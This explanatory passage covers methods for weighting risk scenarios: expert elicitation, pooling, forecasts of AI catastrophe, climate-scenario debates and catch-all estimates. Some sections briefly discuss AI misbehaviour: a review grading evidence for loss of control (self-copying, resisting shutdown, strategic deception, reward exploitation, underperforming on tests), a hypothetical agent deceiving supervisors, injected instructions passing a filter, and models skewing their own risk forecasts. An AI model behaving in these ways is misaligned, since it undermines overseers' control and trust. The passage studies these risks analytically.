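SaferAI followed these steps with nine cybersecurity experts for one of its scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small company. The experts gave a best guess, upper and lower bounds, and their confidence that the true value lay between the bounds. They did this in two rounds, and superforecasters led the discussion in between. The process took eight weeks and cost $10,000, which is why few assessments use it for every number.

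A badly framed question can spoil this work. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise the first report from its expert panel, along with *Introducing LEAP*, its post presenting the panel, after readers spotted an error in how it handled a question that involved predicting other people's judgements. A forecast of what experts will later think is different from the probability of the event.

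Assessors can check the experts by asking them questions to which the assessors already know the answers, such as how many hospitals in another region reported attacks last year. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability an expert gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An expert who gave a probability of 0.9 to something that happened scores 0.01, and one who gave it 0.6 scores 0.16.

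Scoring works poorly for rare events. If the event doesn't happen, forecasts of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent get practically the same score (0.0001 and 0.000001), although they differ by a factor of ten. It also isn't clear that skill carries over to distant risks. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. A good score on next year's questions therefore does little to help choose between two people who disagree about an AI catastrophe by 2100.

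The last step is to pool the estimates. Suppose the five final figures are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.50:

- The mean is 0.15.
- The median is 0.08.
- The geometric mean of the odds, which averages the estimates on a multiplicative scale, gives about 0.09.

One extreme answer can change the mean a lot but has almost no effect on the median. Discounting that answer is a mistake if it came from the one assessor who knows about the break-in. In the tournament, taking the median improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual forecasters, so the median is a reasonable default as long as the assessors also report the spread.

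For a set of weights, the median has a further drawback. Here are three people's weights for a simplified partition:

| | Quiet year | Attack | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second assessor | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Third assessor | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Each person's weights sum to 1, but the medians sum to 0.7. Rescaling the medians to sum to 1 gives the attack a weight of about 0.14. The means always sum to 1 and give the attack a weight of 0.2. Anyone pooling by medians has to rescale them and should report doing so.

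A larger pool of forecasters isn't always more accurate. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest between AI forecasting programs and ten professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus. A team of the ten best programs finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, a statistical tie, while a team of all 274 programs finished 12.08 points behind.

### The trouble with "unlikely"

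Many experts would rather say that an attack is "unlikely" than give a figure, and some think that no figure is justified when the evidence is thin. But people use "unlikely" for very different probabilities, and even official scales define it differently. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses it for probabilities of 0 to 33 per cent, while the standard scale for US intelligence analysts uses it for 20 to 45 per cent.

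With the hospital's conditional risk of 0.2, an "unlikely" attack would add between 0 and 0.066 to the total risk on the climate scale, and between 0.04 and 0.09 on the intelligence scale. Two assessors who both call the attack "unlikely" could therefore calculate total risks on opposite sides of a risk limit.

A fixed scale at least lets readers look up what the writer meant, and it exposes disagreements that a shared word would hide. But the ranges are wide, and they help least with small probabilities. On the intelligence scale, "almost no chance" covers the 0.04 that the hospital gave to an attack combined with a replacement, which was its largest source of risk. It is safest to write the number beside the word every time. The verbal ratings in Anthropic's risk reports present the same difficulty.

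### Current forecasts of AI catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute has collected numerical estimates of AI risk from people and language models. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts about AI every month. In May and June 2026 the institute asked the panel about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end.

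It also asked for the same probability in two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the answers for each scenario.

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute added a dashboard on which four leading AI models forecast similar events, and it takes the unweighted median of their answers. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares the first results with the panel's overall estimates.

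| Median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI models, overall | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts' figures for slow and rapid progress are conditional risks, so one can work out the scenario weights they imply. If these were the only two futures, an overall risk of 2 per cent by 2050 would imply a weight of 0.25 for rapid progress, since 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2. The figures for 2100 would imply a weight of 0.375. The two weights should be equal, because both are for the same event, rapid progress by 2030. They may differ because there are futures between the slow and rapid ones, and because medians from separate questions needn't be consistent, which is also why the medians in the hospital's table didn't sum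 to 1. An assessor who wants to use such a panel should ask it for the scenario weights directly.

The estimates depend heavily on the threshold for harm. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster 70 per cent, of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Some panel members explained that they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

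The AI models' median for 2050 is three times the experts', and the four models' estimates range from 1.5 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. When each model assumed that AI capabilities would reach the upper quartile of its own forecast for March 2027, the estimated risk by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. The models, like the experts, associate faster progress with greater risk.

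### How accurate these forecasters have been

Nobody can yet check a forecast of catastrophe by 2050, so the evidence on accuracy comes from easier questions. Forecasters in general do well on those. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four platforms, in which events happened about as often as the pooled forecasts implied. The analysis also found systematic errors in some high-stakes areas, where a safety assessor would most want to rely on the forecasts.

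Forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four such questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts gave them 24.6 per cent.

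Forecasters did better in a later survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that their median forecast was almost exactly right on a test of very hard mathematics (40 per cent against an actual 40.7), but 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test.

The blogger Scott Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters saw only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, recounts that OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September, and that a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. One large miss is weak evidence of a pattern, but Alexander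 (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that forecasters have underestimated AI every year.

If so, the weight they give to rapid progress is probably too low, and by the panel's own figures, so would be the overall risk estimate. It doesn't follow that their conditional risks are too low, since someone who misjudges how soon AI will prove theorems may still be right about how likely capable AI is to kill people.

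In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, and the institute had itself warned that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. The Metaculus contest is useful here because its professionals competed in 2026, and it also ended in a near tie.

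A second objection is that a system could reach a very good score on the benchmark mainly by copying market prices. Some of the questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested 527 forecasters, none of which reliably beat the price it was given. A system can't copy a price for a question about AI catastrophe on which no good market exists.

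Alexander adds that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. A scenario-based assessment consists largely of conditional questions, so for now the dashboard is better as an easily obtained second opinion, and as a way of seeing when estimates shift, than as a source of weights. Jackson and colleagues also point out that the models are estimating the danger from systems like themselves, and a model that understood this could skew its answers.

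### Many small estimates or one large one

An assessor who relies on experts still has to choose what to ask them. SaferAI asks about components of the risk, multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. It breaks an attempt into steps, and experts estimate the chance of completing each step for attackers with AI models of a given strength. A computer then draws many random values from the experts' ranges to get a range for the total.

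Jackson and colleagues compare this with a second approach that some of them had developed, which uses Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which the probability of each variable depends on the variables that point to it. The network is meant to estimate whether the threat as a whole crosses a risk threshold, so it includes defences and represents links between variables directly. But a variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations, and an ordinary network can't contain loops, such as defenders reacting to attackers who then change their methods.

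The review and its 22 workshop experts concluded that neither approach is best for every question, and that assessors should run several models and compare them. Two models might disagree widely about the yearly damage and still rank three safeguards in the same order, which is enough to choose between them. Comparing models is sensible, but their agreement is weaker evidence if they rely on the same experts or assumptions. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check such models against the catastrophes they describe. They suggest testing parts of the models, for example by comparing an estimate with the results of a trial that measures how much an AI model helps novice hackers.

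Other researchers doubt that AI risk estimates should be built from components, and would ask experts for the total risk directly. They argue mainly that the largest uncertainties are in how the components interact. If attacks become very profitable, more people will attempt them. If losses mount, companies will spend more on defence and governments may intervene. An expert estimating the total can allow for these responses, but multiplying fixed factors leaves them out. On this view, experts who agree on every component but disagree about the total must be rejecting the model that connects the components, and the model's result hides that disagreement. This is less of a problem for reactor models, because engineers know how a plant's parts are connected.

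SaferAI's researchers still prefer estimating components to estimating the total, because components are easier to estimate and show where the risk comes from. They also say that experts asked about the total may each picture a different attack, which makes it unclear whether they disagree about the risk or are answering different questions. Some older studies found that estimating parts gives better results than estimating the whole, but those studies weren't about AI, and SaferAI hasn't yet compared the two methods directly.

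Suppose experts split an estimate into five components that are multiplied together, and they typically miss each component by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor of about five. If all five errors go in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 32. Splitting is therefore more accurate than a direct estimate that would miss by a factor of ten, but only if the errors are independent. With AI they may well not be, since an expert who underestimates the models will underestimate how much they help at every step.

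It is best to estimate the likelihood both directly and from its components, starting with the direct estimate so that the components don't influence it. Suppose the hospital's experts directly estimate the chance of an attack at 0.10, but their components multiply to 0.03. Averaging the two would leave the gap unexplained, so the managers should ask the experts how they think an attack would happen. If several mention a stolen staff password, which the chain left out, the managers can add that route and calculate again. If nobody can name a missing route, 0.10 was probably too high.

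## Whether to use numbers at all

All the methods for assigning likelihoods produce a number, and many people who work with scenarios would rather not have one. Scenario planners ask an organisation to imagine several futures, so that it notices risks it would otherwise miss, and then to look for plans that work in all of them. Hospital managers who see 0.69 beside the quiet year may stop reading there and not plan for an attack during a change of model, which has a weight of only 0.04 but contributes the most risk.

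### The case against weights

Some futures have no track record and no agreed model. In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) use the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works, how likely its inputs are or how to value the results. Experts will still give a probability if asked, and readers then tend to treat it as a fact about the world. Lempert and colleagues add that decision-makers find probabilities most credible when they suit their own values. For example, the head of IT would believe the expert who said 0.02, while the security officer would believe the one who said 0.50.

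Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues point out in *The Scenario Culture* (2019) that an exact path, such as a series of year-by-year electricity prices, can't sensibly have a probability. Broad classes of futures avoid this problem, as they did for the nuclear waste repository.

Broad classes don't help when the decision changes the likelihoods. For example, an agent with access to everything is a more attractive target than one that can only restart servers. The managers therefore need separate weights for each option, so they have to make more estimates from the same limited evidence.

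### Twenty-five years of argument over climate scenarios

In its 2000 *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios for greenhouse-gas emissions in the 21st century. It described scenarios as images of the future, neither predictions nor forecasts, and declined to say which were likelier. Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, objected that the world must assess how likely global warming is before it can combat it. Two months later Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, replied that researchers should study all the potential outcomes rather than try to guess the likeliest.

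That same month, Wigley and Raper calculated probabilities anyway in *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*. The IPCC had projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100 without giving likelihoods, so Wigley and Raper treated 35 of its scenarios as equally likely and combined them with ranges for the climate's response. They found a 90 per cent chance of warming between 1.7 and 4.9°C, and a 0.6 per cent chance of more than 5.8°C. These figures depend on how many scenarios of each kind the IPCC happened to write. Ten more scenarios with very high emissions would have raised the calculated chance of extreme warming without any new evidence. Wigley and Raper said that the assumption of equal likelihood needed more investigation.

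The argument resumed in 2020 over RCP8.5, a very-high-emissions scenario. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters called it a highly unlikely worst case and asked the IPCC for probabilities, since users would otherwise supply their own. In *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis*, Lawrence, Haasnoot and Lempert (2020) agreed that the IPCC should say RCP8.5 was not among the most likely scenarios, but they opposed a single set of probabilities. Flood defences can last more than 50 years, and planners who prepare only for the likely range may face expensive changes later. Lawrence et al. preferred short-term steps that keep options open, with agreed signals for changing course.

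In 2021 the IPCC again did not estimate likelihoods for emissions scenarios, but it described the likelihood of very high emissions as low. *Impacts and risks of "realistic" global warming projections for the 21st century* (2024) quotes that remark in arguing that policy should rest on moderate scenarios alone. The EDHEC Climate Institute's *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* (2025) tries to supply the missing likelihoods.

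According to Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, climate modellers have since dropped the highest scenarios because a century dominated by coal is no longer plausible. The seven new scenarios lead to warming of 1.6 to 3.3°C by 2100, compared with 1.5 to 4.7°C for the previous set. Dropping a scenario for that reason amounts to giving it a weight close to zero. Hausfather does give probabilities within a scenario, such as a one-in-four chance of passing 4°C by 2150 in the one closest to today's policies. Climate scientists thus estimate risks conditional on a scenario without giving weights to the scenarios themselves.

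In May 2026 President Donald Trump cited the new climate scenarios as an admission that earlier projections had been wrong. *Trump Misrepresents Climate Change Scenarios* (Yandell, 2026) explains that the revision was scheduled and partly reflects progress in moving away from fossil fuels. A published weight might have made the change harder to misread, since readers would not expect a scenario with a weight of 3 per cent to come true. But anyone assigning a weight in 2000 would have had to predict how far governments would respond to the warnings.

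Whether it makes sense to weight emissions scenarios by likelihood depends on who is deciding. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report of the US Climate Change Science Program, points out that a port manager can hardly affect global emissions. So the manager may reasonably ignore extreme scenarios that governments would probably prevent. A government setting climate policy can't, because it would contradict itself if it left out high emissions on the assumption of strict policies and then concluded that strict policies were unnecessary.

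### A decision implies a judgement of likelihood

The main reply to the critics is that a decision-maker can't avoid judging likelihood by refusing to write it down. Suppose the hospital's managers will accept a total risk of at most 0.05, and consider only two scenarios, the quiet year (conditional risk 0.01) and the attack (0.20). The total stays within the limit if the weight of the attack is below 0.21, so managers who approve the agent are acting as if the weight is that low. Approval doesn't commit them to any particular figure below 0.21, however, so the reply shows less than its supporters sometimes suggest.

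Readers also tend to treat unweighted scenarios as equally likely. In 2014, a manager at National Grid, which then published Britain's best-known energy scenarios, said the company applied no probabilities to them and liked to believe each was "equally plausible". Wheatcroft and colleagues note that this arguably endorses the view that no scenario is more likely than another. Equal weights for the hospital's five scenarios would give the agent a total risk of 0.208, more than three times the managers' figure of 0.0587.

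### Ranking, intervals and possibility scores

Wheatcroft and colleagues suggest ranking the scenarios as a simple alternative. The assessors compare the scenarios in pairs, judging which is more likely, until they have an order. At the hospital, the order from most to least likely might be the quiet year, replacement only, attack only, the catch-all, and attack and replacement together. People can often agree on an order when they can't agree on figures, but the same order can fit very different levels of risk. The agent's total risk is close to 0.01 if the quiet year is almost certain, and close to 0.208 if all five scenarios are almost equally likely.

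Assessors can give each scenario a probability interval, which runs from the lowest to the highest weight they could defend. They then check that the lower limits sum to no more than 1 and the upper limits to at least 1. For example, they might give the quiet year 0.60 to 0.90, all the other named scenarios together 0.05 to 0.30, and the catch-all 0.01 to 0.15. The lower limits sum to 0.66 and the upper limits to 1.35, so at least one set of weights within the intervals sums to 1.

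A probability interval also shows how much the forecaster knows. A forecaster may say 50 per cent because half of a good set of simulations produced the event, or because nobody has any idea. The interval could be 45 to 55 per cent in the first case and 0 to 100 per cent in the second. But experts routinely underestimate their uncertainty, so their intervals are often too narrow.

Possibility scores measure how well the evidence supports each outcome, from 0 to 1, and needn't sum to 1. *Communicating Risk with Possibility, Not Probability* (Lawson, 2024) uses them to forecast winter ozone pollution in Utah, which builds up when the wind is calm and the snow is deep. On one day, the wind scores 0.77 for calm and the snow scores 0.38 for deep. Both conditions must hold, so the possibility of elevated ozone is the smaller score, 0.38. Lawson then adds an "unsure" category, equal to 1 minus the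 highest score given to any outcome.

In the hospital example, suppose the evidence that attackers are interested scores 0.7 and the evidence that the filter can fail scores 0.5. An attack needs both, so it gets the lower of the two scores, 0.5. If the quiet year scores 0.8 and a replacement scores 0.6, the "unsure" remainder is 0.2, the gap between the highest score and 1. The assessors could divide every score by 0.8 to raise the highest to 1, but this would remove the remainder and imply that their list covers everything.

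The remainder, "unsure", isn't a weight for the catch-all scenario. It would fall to 0 if better evidence raised the quiet year's score to 1, even if nobody had learned anything about undescribed futures. Lawson treats a possibility as an upper limit on probability, which suits cautious users. He acknowledges, however, that researchers still need a way to evaluate such forecasts.

### Choosing what works in the widest range of futures

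Robust decision-making starts with the options. The analysts test each one in many futures, look for the futures where it does badly, and try to improve it. Real studies use computers to generate very large sets of scenarios, but the hospital can do it with five. It has three options: give the agent full access, keep it out of the pharmacy system, or leave everything to staff. The conditional risks are invented:

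| Scenario | Full access | Restricted agent | Staff only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet year | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.035 |
| Replacement only | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.035 |
| Attack only | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.035 |
| Attack and replacement | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.035 |
| Catch-all | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

1. Set an acceptable risk within each scenario, say 0.05.
2. Count where each option meets it. Full access does so in two scenarios, the restricted agent in three and staff in all five.
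3. Look at the failures and try to fix them. The restricted agent fails when an attack coincides with a replacement. If the hospital suspends it after any replacement until it passes new tests, that risk might fall from 0.08 to 0.03.
4. Work out which likelihoods still matter. The restricted agent now has a risk of at most 0.03 in every named scenario, compared with 0.035 for staff, but it does worse in the catch-all. It is safer overall, whatever the weights of the named scenarios, as long as the catch-all's weight is below about 7 per cent.

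The managers started with five uncertain weights and now need to argue about only one, which is why Lempert and colleagues recommend the approach. They don't object to using probabilities at the last step. Stopping at the second step would have been a mistake because, although staff pass in every scenario, even the unimproved restricted agent has a lower total risk on the managers' weights, 0.030 against 0.036 for staff.

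Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that analysts still choose the models, ranges and options. Those choices can depend on judgements of likelihood. Wheatcroft and colleagues make this point about least worst regret, a rule that National Grid has used and described as independent of probabilities. An option's regret in a scenario is how much worse it does than the best option there, and the rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. With all the rows of the table included, the rule picks staff, whose largest regret is 0.025. If somebody judges the last two rows too unlikely and deletes them, the rule picks the restricted agent, whose largest regret is then 0.01.

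### Plausibility grades and the evidence on loss of control

A plausibility grade describes the state of the evidence for a claim. *Formalizing Scenario Analysis* (McBurney and Parsons, 2002) bases the grade on the arguments people have made so far. Suppose the security officer argues that a support message can carry instructions to the agent. If nobody objects, the claim is "probable". It loses that grade if the head of IT objects that the filter blocks such messages. If the officer then gets a message past the filter, that answers the objection and the claim becomes "accepted". None of these grades depends on how often attacks happen.

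Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, grade the evidence that AI agents could escape their developers' control. They took eight properties that earlier work treats as necessary for this and examined 19 studies. Three reviewers judged whether each study measures the property, covers all of it and would carry over to real use. A serious failure on any of these makes a result "speculative". Otherwise it is weakly or highly plausible, or implausible if the study points the other way. The reviewers also worked out how stricter and more generous scoring would change the grades:

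| Property | Strict | Reviewers' own | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (pursuing goals autonomously) | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Copying itself and surviving elsewhere | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Learning an unintended goal | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
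| Exploiting flaws in its training rewards | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Resisting shutdown | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Awareness of itself and its situation | Highly implausible | Weakly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues give no probabilities because most of the studies contain none and because they find a judgement of the evidence easier to defend than an exact figure. They also decline to combine the eight grades. Even if every property is necessary, nobody knows whether all eight together would be enough, and there is no validated model of how they interact. For example, an AI model may need to recognise a test before it can deliberately underperform on it. Treating the properties separately could therefore make the danger look larger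 or smaller than it is.

They do call loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, but they use the phrase to summarize the evidence, not to mean "unlikely". The evidence comes from systems available up to mid-2025, so the grade for situational awareness is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

A regulator can use the grades to decide what to investigate. Uuk and colleagues recommend more realistic tests, incident reporting and independent evaluators, with better measurement of situational awareness as the highest priority. Waiting for a grade of "highly plausible" before acting would be risky, because responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities under realistic conditions.

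A regulator can't put a grade such as "weakly plausible" into the weighted sum or compare it with a risk limit. Suppose the hospital's total risk is 0.028 and its limit is 0.05. It then adds a scenario in which the restricted agent deceives its supervisors, with a conditional risk of 0.3, and reduces the quiet year's weight by the same amount as the new scenario's weight. A weight of 0.001 would hardly change the total, while a weight of 0.1 would raise it to 0.056, and "weakly plausible" could describe either weight. However, the managers can calculate that the total would exceed the limit only if the scenario's weight were above about 0.08, and ask experts whether it could be that high.

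### When to use which

That calculation is a good place to start in any assessment. If everyone agrees which side of the critical value a weight falls on, the managers can decide without an exact figure. Otherwise the choice depends on the evidence and the decision:

- Single numbers suit scenarios that form a partition and have relevant counts or a tested model behind them. They are most useful when the decision-maker has to compare the total with a limit or divide money between risks, and has few ways to hedge.
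- Intervals suit evidence that rules out some weights but can't settle on one, or experts who still disagree after discussion. The assessors should carry both ends through to the total. If the limit falls between the two results, a cautious decision-maker waits or adds safeguards.
- No weights are needed when one option is at least as safe as the others in every scenario, or when the task is only to find weaknesses or choose what to study. Weights are also best left out when the decision itself largely determines which scenario occurs. If nobody can defend even a wide interval, the managers should look for a cheap safeguard or a trial they can reverse, and should not claim that the system meets a limit on total risk.

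## Setting the weight of the catch-all scenario

The managers gave the catch-all a weight of 0.05 without any evidence, yet it accounts for a quarter of the total risk of 0.0587 for the agent with full access. If they had chosen 0.15 and reduced the other weights in proportion, the total would have been 0.084. They can't question experts about a future nobody has described as they would about an attack, but they can estimate its likelihood indirectly. This is worth the effort because people who simply guess tend to guess far too low when the list of scenarios has large gaps.

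### Experiments with missing branches

The best-known evidence comes from experiments published in 1978 by the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, in which people looked at a fault tree of possible reasons a car won't start. According to *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), the full tree had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and mischief, and a seventh for "all other problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch.

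Two more groups of students saw trees with only three of the six named branches and were told that the named categories probably didn't cover everything. A student who allowed for the missing ignition branch would have counted ignition failures under "all other problems". That category should therefore have received the share it had in the full tree plus the shares of the removed branches.

| Group (number of people) | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have received |
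|---|---|---|---|
| Students (93) | None | 7.8% | |
| Students (29) | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students (26) | Battery, fuel system, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics (13) | None | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics (16) | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, which seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved 41 per cent of the missing share into the catch-all, while students who saw the same tree moved 16 per cent. But the mechanics still gave the catch-all only half the share it should have had.

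In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. This is worse for a safety assessment, because a short list can then lower the estimate of total risk as well as the weight of the catch-all. The original paper, *Fault trees*, also reports that people judged a branch more important when it was split into two.

The experiments are good evidence that experience doesn't eliminate the error, but they don't provide a correction factor, such as doubling or tripling any catch-all that assessors have guessed. The "correct" shares in the table are other people's estimates, and nobody compared them with records of real breakdowns. The researchers also removed very large branches, which the students with the full tree had blamed for 39 and 53 per cent of failures. Assessors who have worked through a checklist and both kinds of tree have probably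 found the most common scenarios, so the ones they miss should account for a smaller share.

### Why the missing part gets too little

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, s, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A, as against everything else, is:

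P(A) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(not A)]

Listing the parts of an event, which psychologists call unpacking, usually makes people judge the event more likely. For example, people give a higher probability to dying from "heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" than to dying from "a natural cause", although the two mean the same. *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026) found that unpacking also raised estimates of quantities, in this case carbon dioxide emissions from travel. Unpacking doesn't always raise a judgement, and listing only far-fetched examples can lower it.

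Suppose the hospital's named scenarios have a combined support of 19 and "anything else" has a support of 1, so the catch-all's weight is 1/20, or 0.05. If dividing the attack into five kinds raises the support of the named scenarios to 24, the catch-all's weight falls to 0.04, although nobody has learned anything about undescribed futures. Brenner and Koehler call a hypothesis that doesn't list its parts an "implicit disjunction". A catch-all is always an implicit disjunction, so it is at a disadvantage beside any detailed list.

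Tversky and Koehler also found that unpacking distorts judgements of frequency less than judgements of probability. The managers could therefore ask how many of 100 similar hospitals would experience something that none of the scenarios describes. This might help a little, but the students and mechanics were already answering a question about frequency.

Craig Fox and Robert Clemen offer a rival explanation in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*. They suggest that people start by giving every listed event the same probability and then adjust too little. An equal share is 14 per cent with seven branches and 25 per cent with four, so removing three branches would raise the catch-all somewhat even if nobody thought about what was missing. This fits the students' answers.

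If Fox and Clemen are right, a guessed weight for the catch-all can also be too high. It would drift towards an equal share, which is 0.2 beside four named scenarios and 0.02 beside 49. The wording of the question matters too. People may think of two possible answers when asked "Will Sunday be the hottest day of the week?" but seven when asked "Which day will be hottest?" *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, which repeats an experiment by Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich, supports the effect but finds that it depends more on context than expected.

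The managers can check whether the wording of the question affects the catch-all weight by asking two groups different questions. One group fills in the whole table, and the other estimates only how likely it is that the year will fit none of the descriptions, a question that pulls answers towards a half. If the groups give the catch-all 0.05 and 0.20, the managers know that much of whatever figure they use comes from the wording.

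In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) consider three more specific causes. People may not think of the missing problems, may count them under a branch that is still listed, or may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. These causes call for different remedies. Clearer definitions would help people who put a faulty ignition switch under "battery", but not people who never thought of the ignition.

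### Asking how a surprise could arrive

Search-and-rescue planners routinely use an explicit catch-all. They divide a map into segments, give each a probability of containing the missing person, and assign some probability to the "rest of the world", which nobody searches at first. According to *Cognition in the woods* (Hill, 2012), searches most often fail to find someone in reasonable time because the person had left the search area and the planners extended it too late. The US Coast Guard calls a similar fixation "scenario lock".

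Hill gave 32 trained planners a map and a fictional case of a deer hunter lost in a forest. Each planner first estimated the probabilities that he was inside and outside the marked area. Half then estimated probabilities for five segments of the area, and the other half for five routes by which he could have left it. Everyone then estimated the two overall probabilities again.

Planners who had considered the routes out raised their estimate for the rest of the world from 0.19 to 0.22 on average. Those who had considered the segments lowered it from 0.16 to 0.14. Only 11 of the 32 planners raised their estimate for the possibility they had broken down, and Hill found no sign that experienced planners were less prone to this. The effect is small, and nobody can say which answers were better because the case was fictional. But normal practice resembles considering the segments, the task that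 lowered the estimate.

A low starting figure keeps later figures lower, because planners revise it with Bayes' theorem as they search. Suppose a complete search has an 80 per cent chance of finding somebody inside the area. If the planners start with 0.17 for the rest of the world and find nobody, the new figure is 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.83 × 0.2), or about 0.51. If they start with 0.05, the new figure is only 0.21, and it passes one half only after a second complete search also finds nobody.

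The hospital can use the exercise with the routes. The managers list the ways an undescribed event might reach the agent: through the supplier, through another system it exchanges data with, through staff who find a new use for it, or through a change in the law. They estimate how likely a surprise is by each route and compare the sum with their first guess. If a route brings a specific event to mind, they should move that event from the catch-all to the named scenarios before adding up the estimates.

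### Counting years without a surprise

Kaplan and Garrick proposed a Bayesian method whose evidence is that no unlisted event has occurred in all the years of operation so far.

Kaplan and Garrick give no worked figures, but the calculation is short. It assumes that surprises occur at random at a constant rate. It also needs a prior, a statement of what the analyst believed about the rate before seeing the record. With the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for someone who knows very little, the estimate is:

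mean rate = (number of events + 0.5) / years of experience

With 1,000 system-years and no events, the mean rate is 0.0005 a year. The 95 per cent upper limit is about 0.0019, so the analyst is 95 per cent confident that the rate is lower than that. A common rule that uses no prior divides three by the number of system-years, which gives a limit of 0.003. At that rate, the chance of seeing no events in 1,000 system-years would be about 5 per cent.

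Suppose hospitals have run agents like this one for a combined ten system-years with no surprises. The mean is then 0.5/10, or 0.05 a year, and the upper limit is 0.19. A yearly rate as small as 0.05 is almost the same as a yearly probability, so the mean happens to match the weight the managers guessed. For their own staff they guessed 0.01, and it would take 50 years without a surprise to bring the mean that low.

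With so little experience, the choice of prior matters a lot. A uniform prior, which is also common, replaces the 0.5 in the formula with 1 and doubles the estimate to 0.10. The managers should report the result with both priors, along with the upper limit.

Assessors should also label the upper limit clearly. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, criticises physicists who drew too much comfort from a limit. They had argued from astronomical evidence that ten years of experiments at a particle collider had less than a 2 in 100 million chance of destroying the Earth, and that it would therefore be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. But if the risk were at that limit, the chance of destroying the Earth over that period would be about 63 per cent. Kent points out that such arguments give only an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of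 it.

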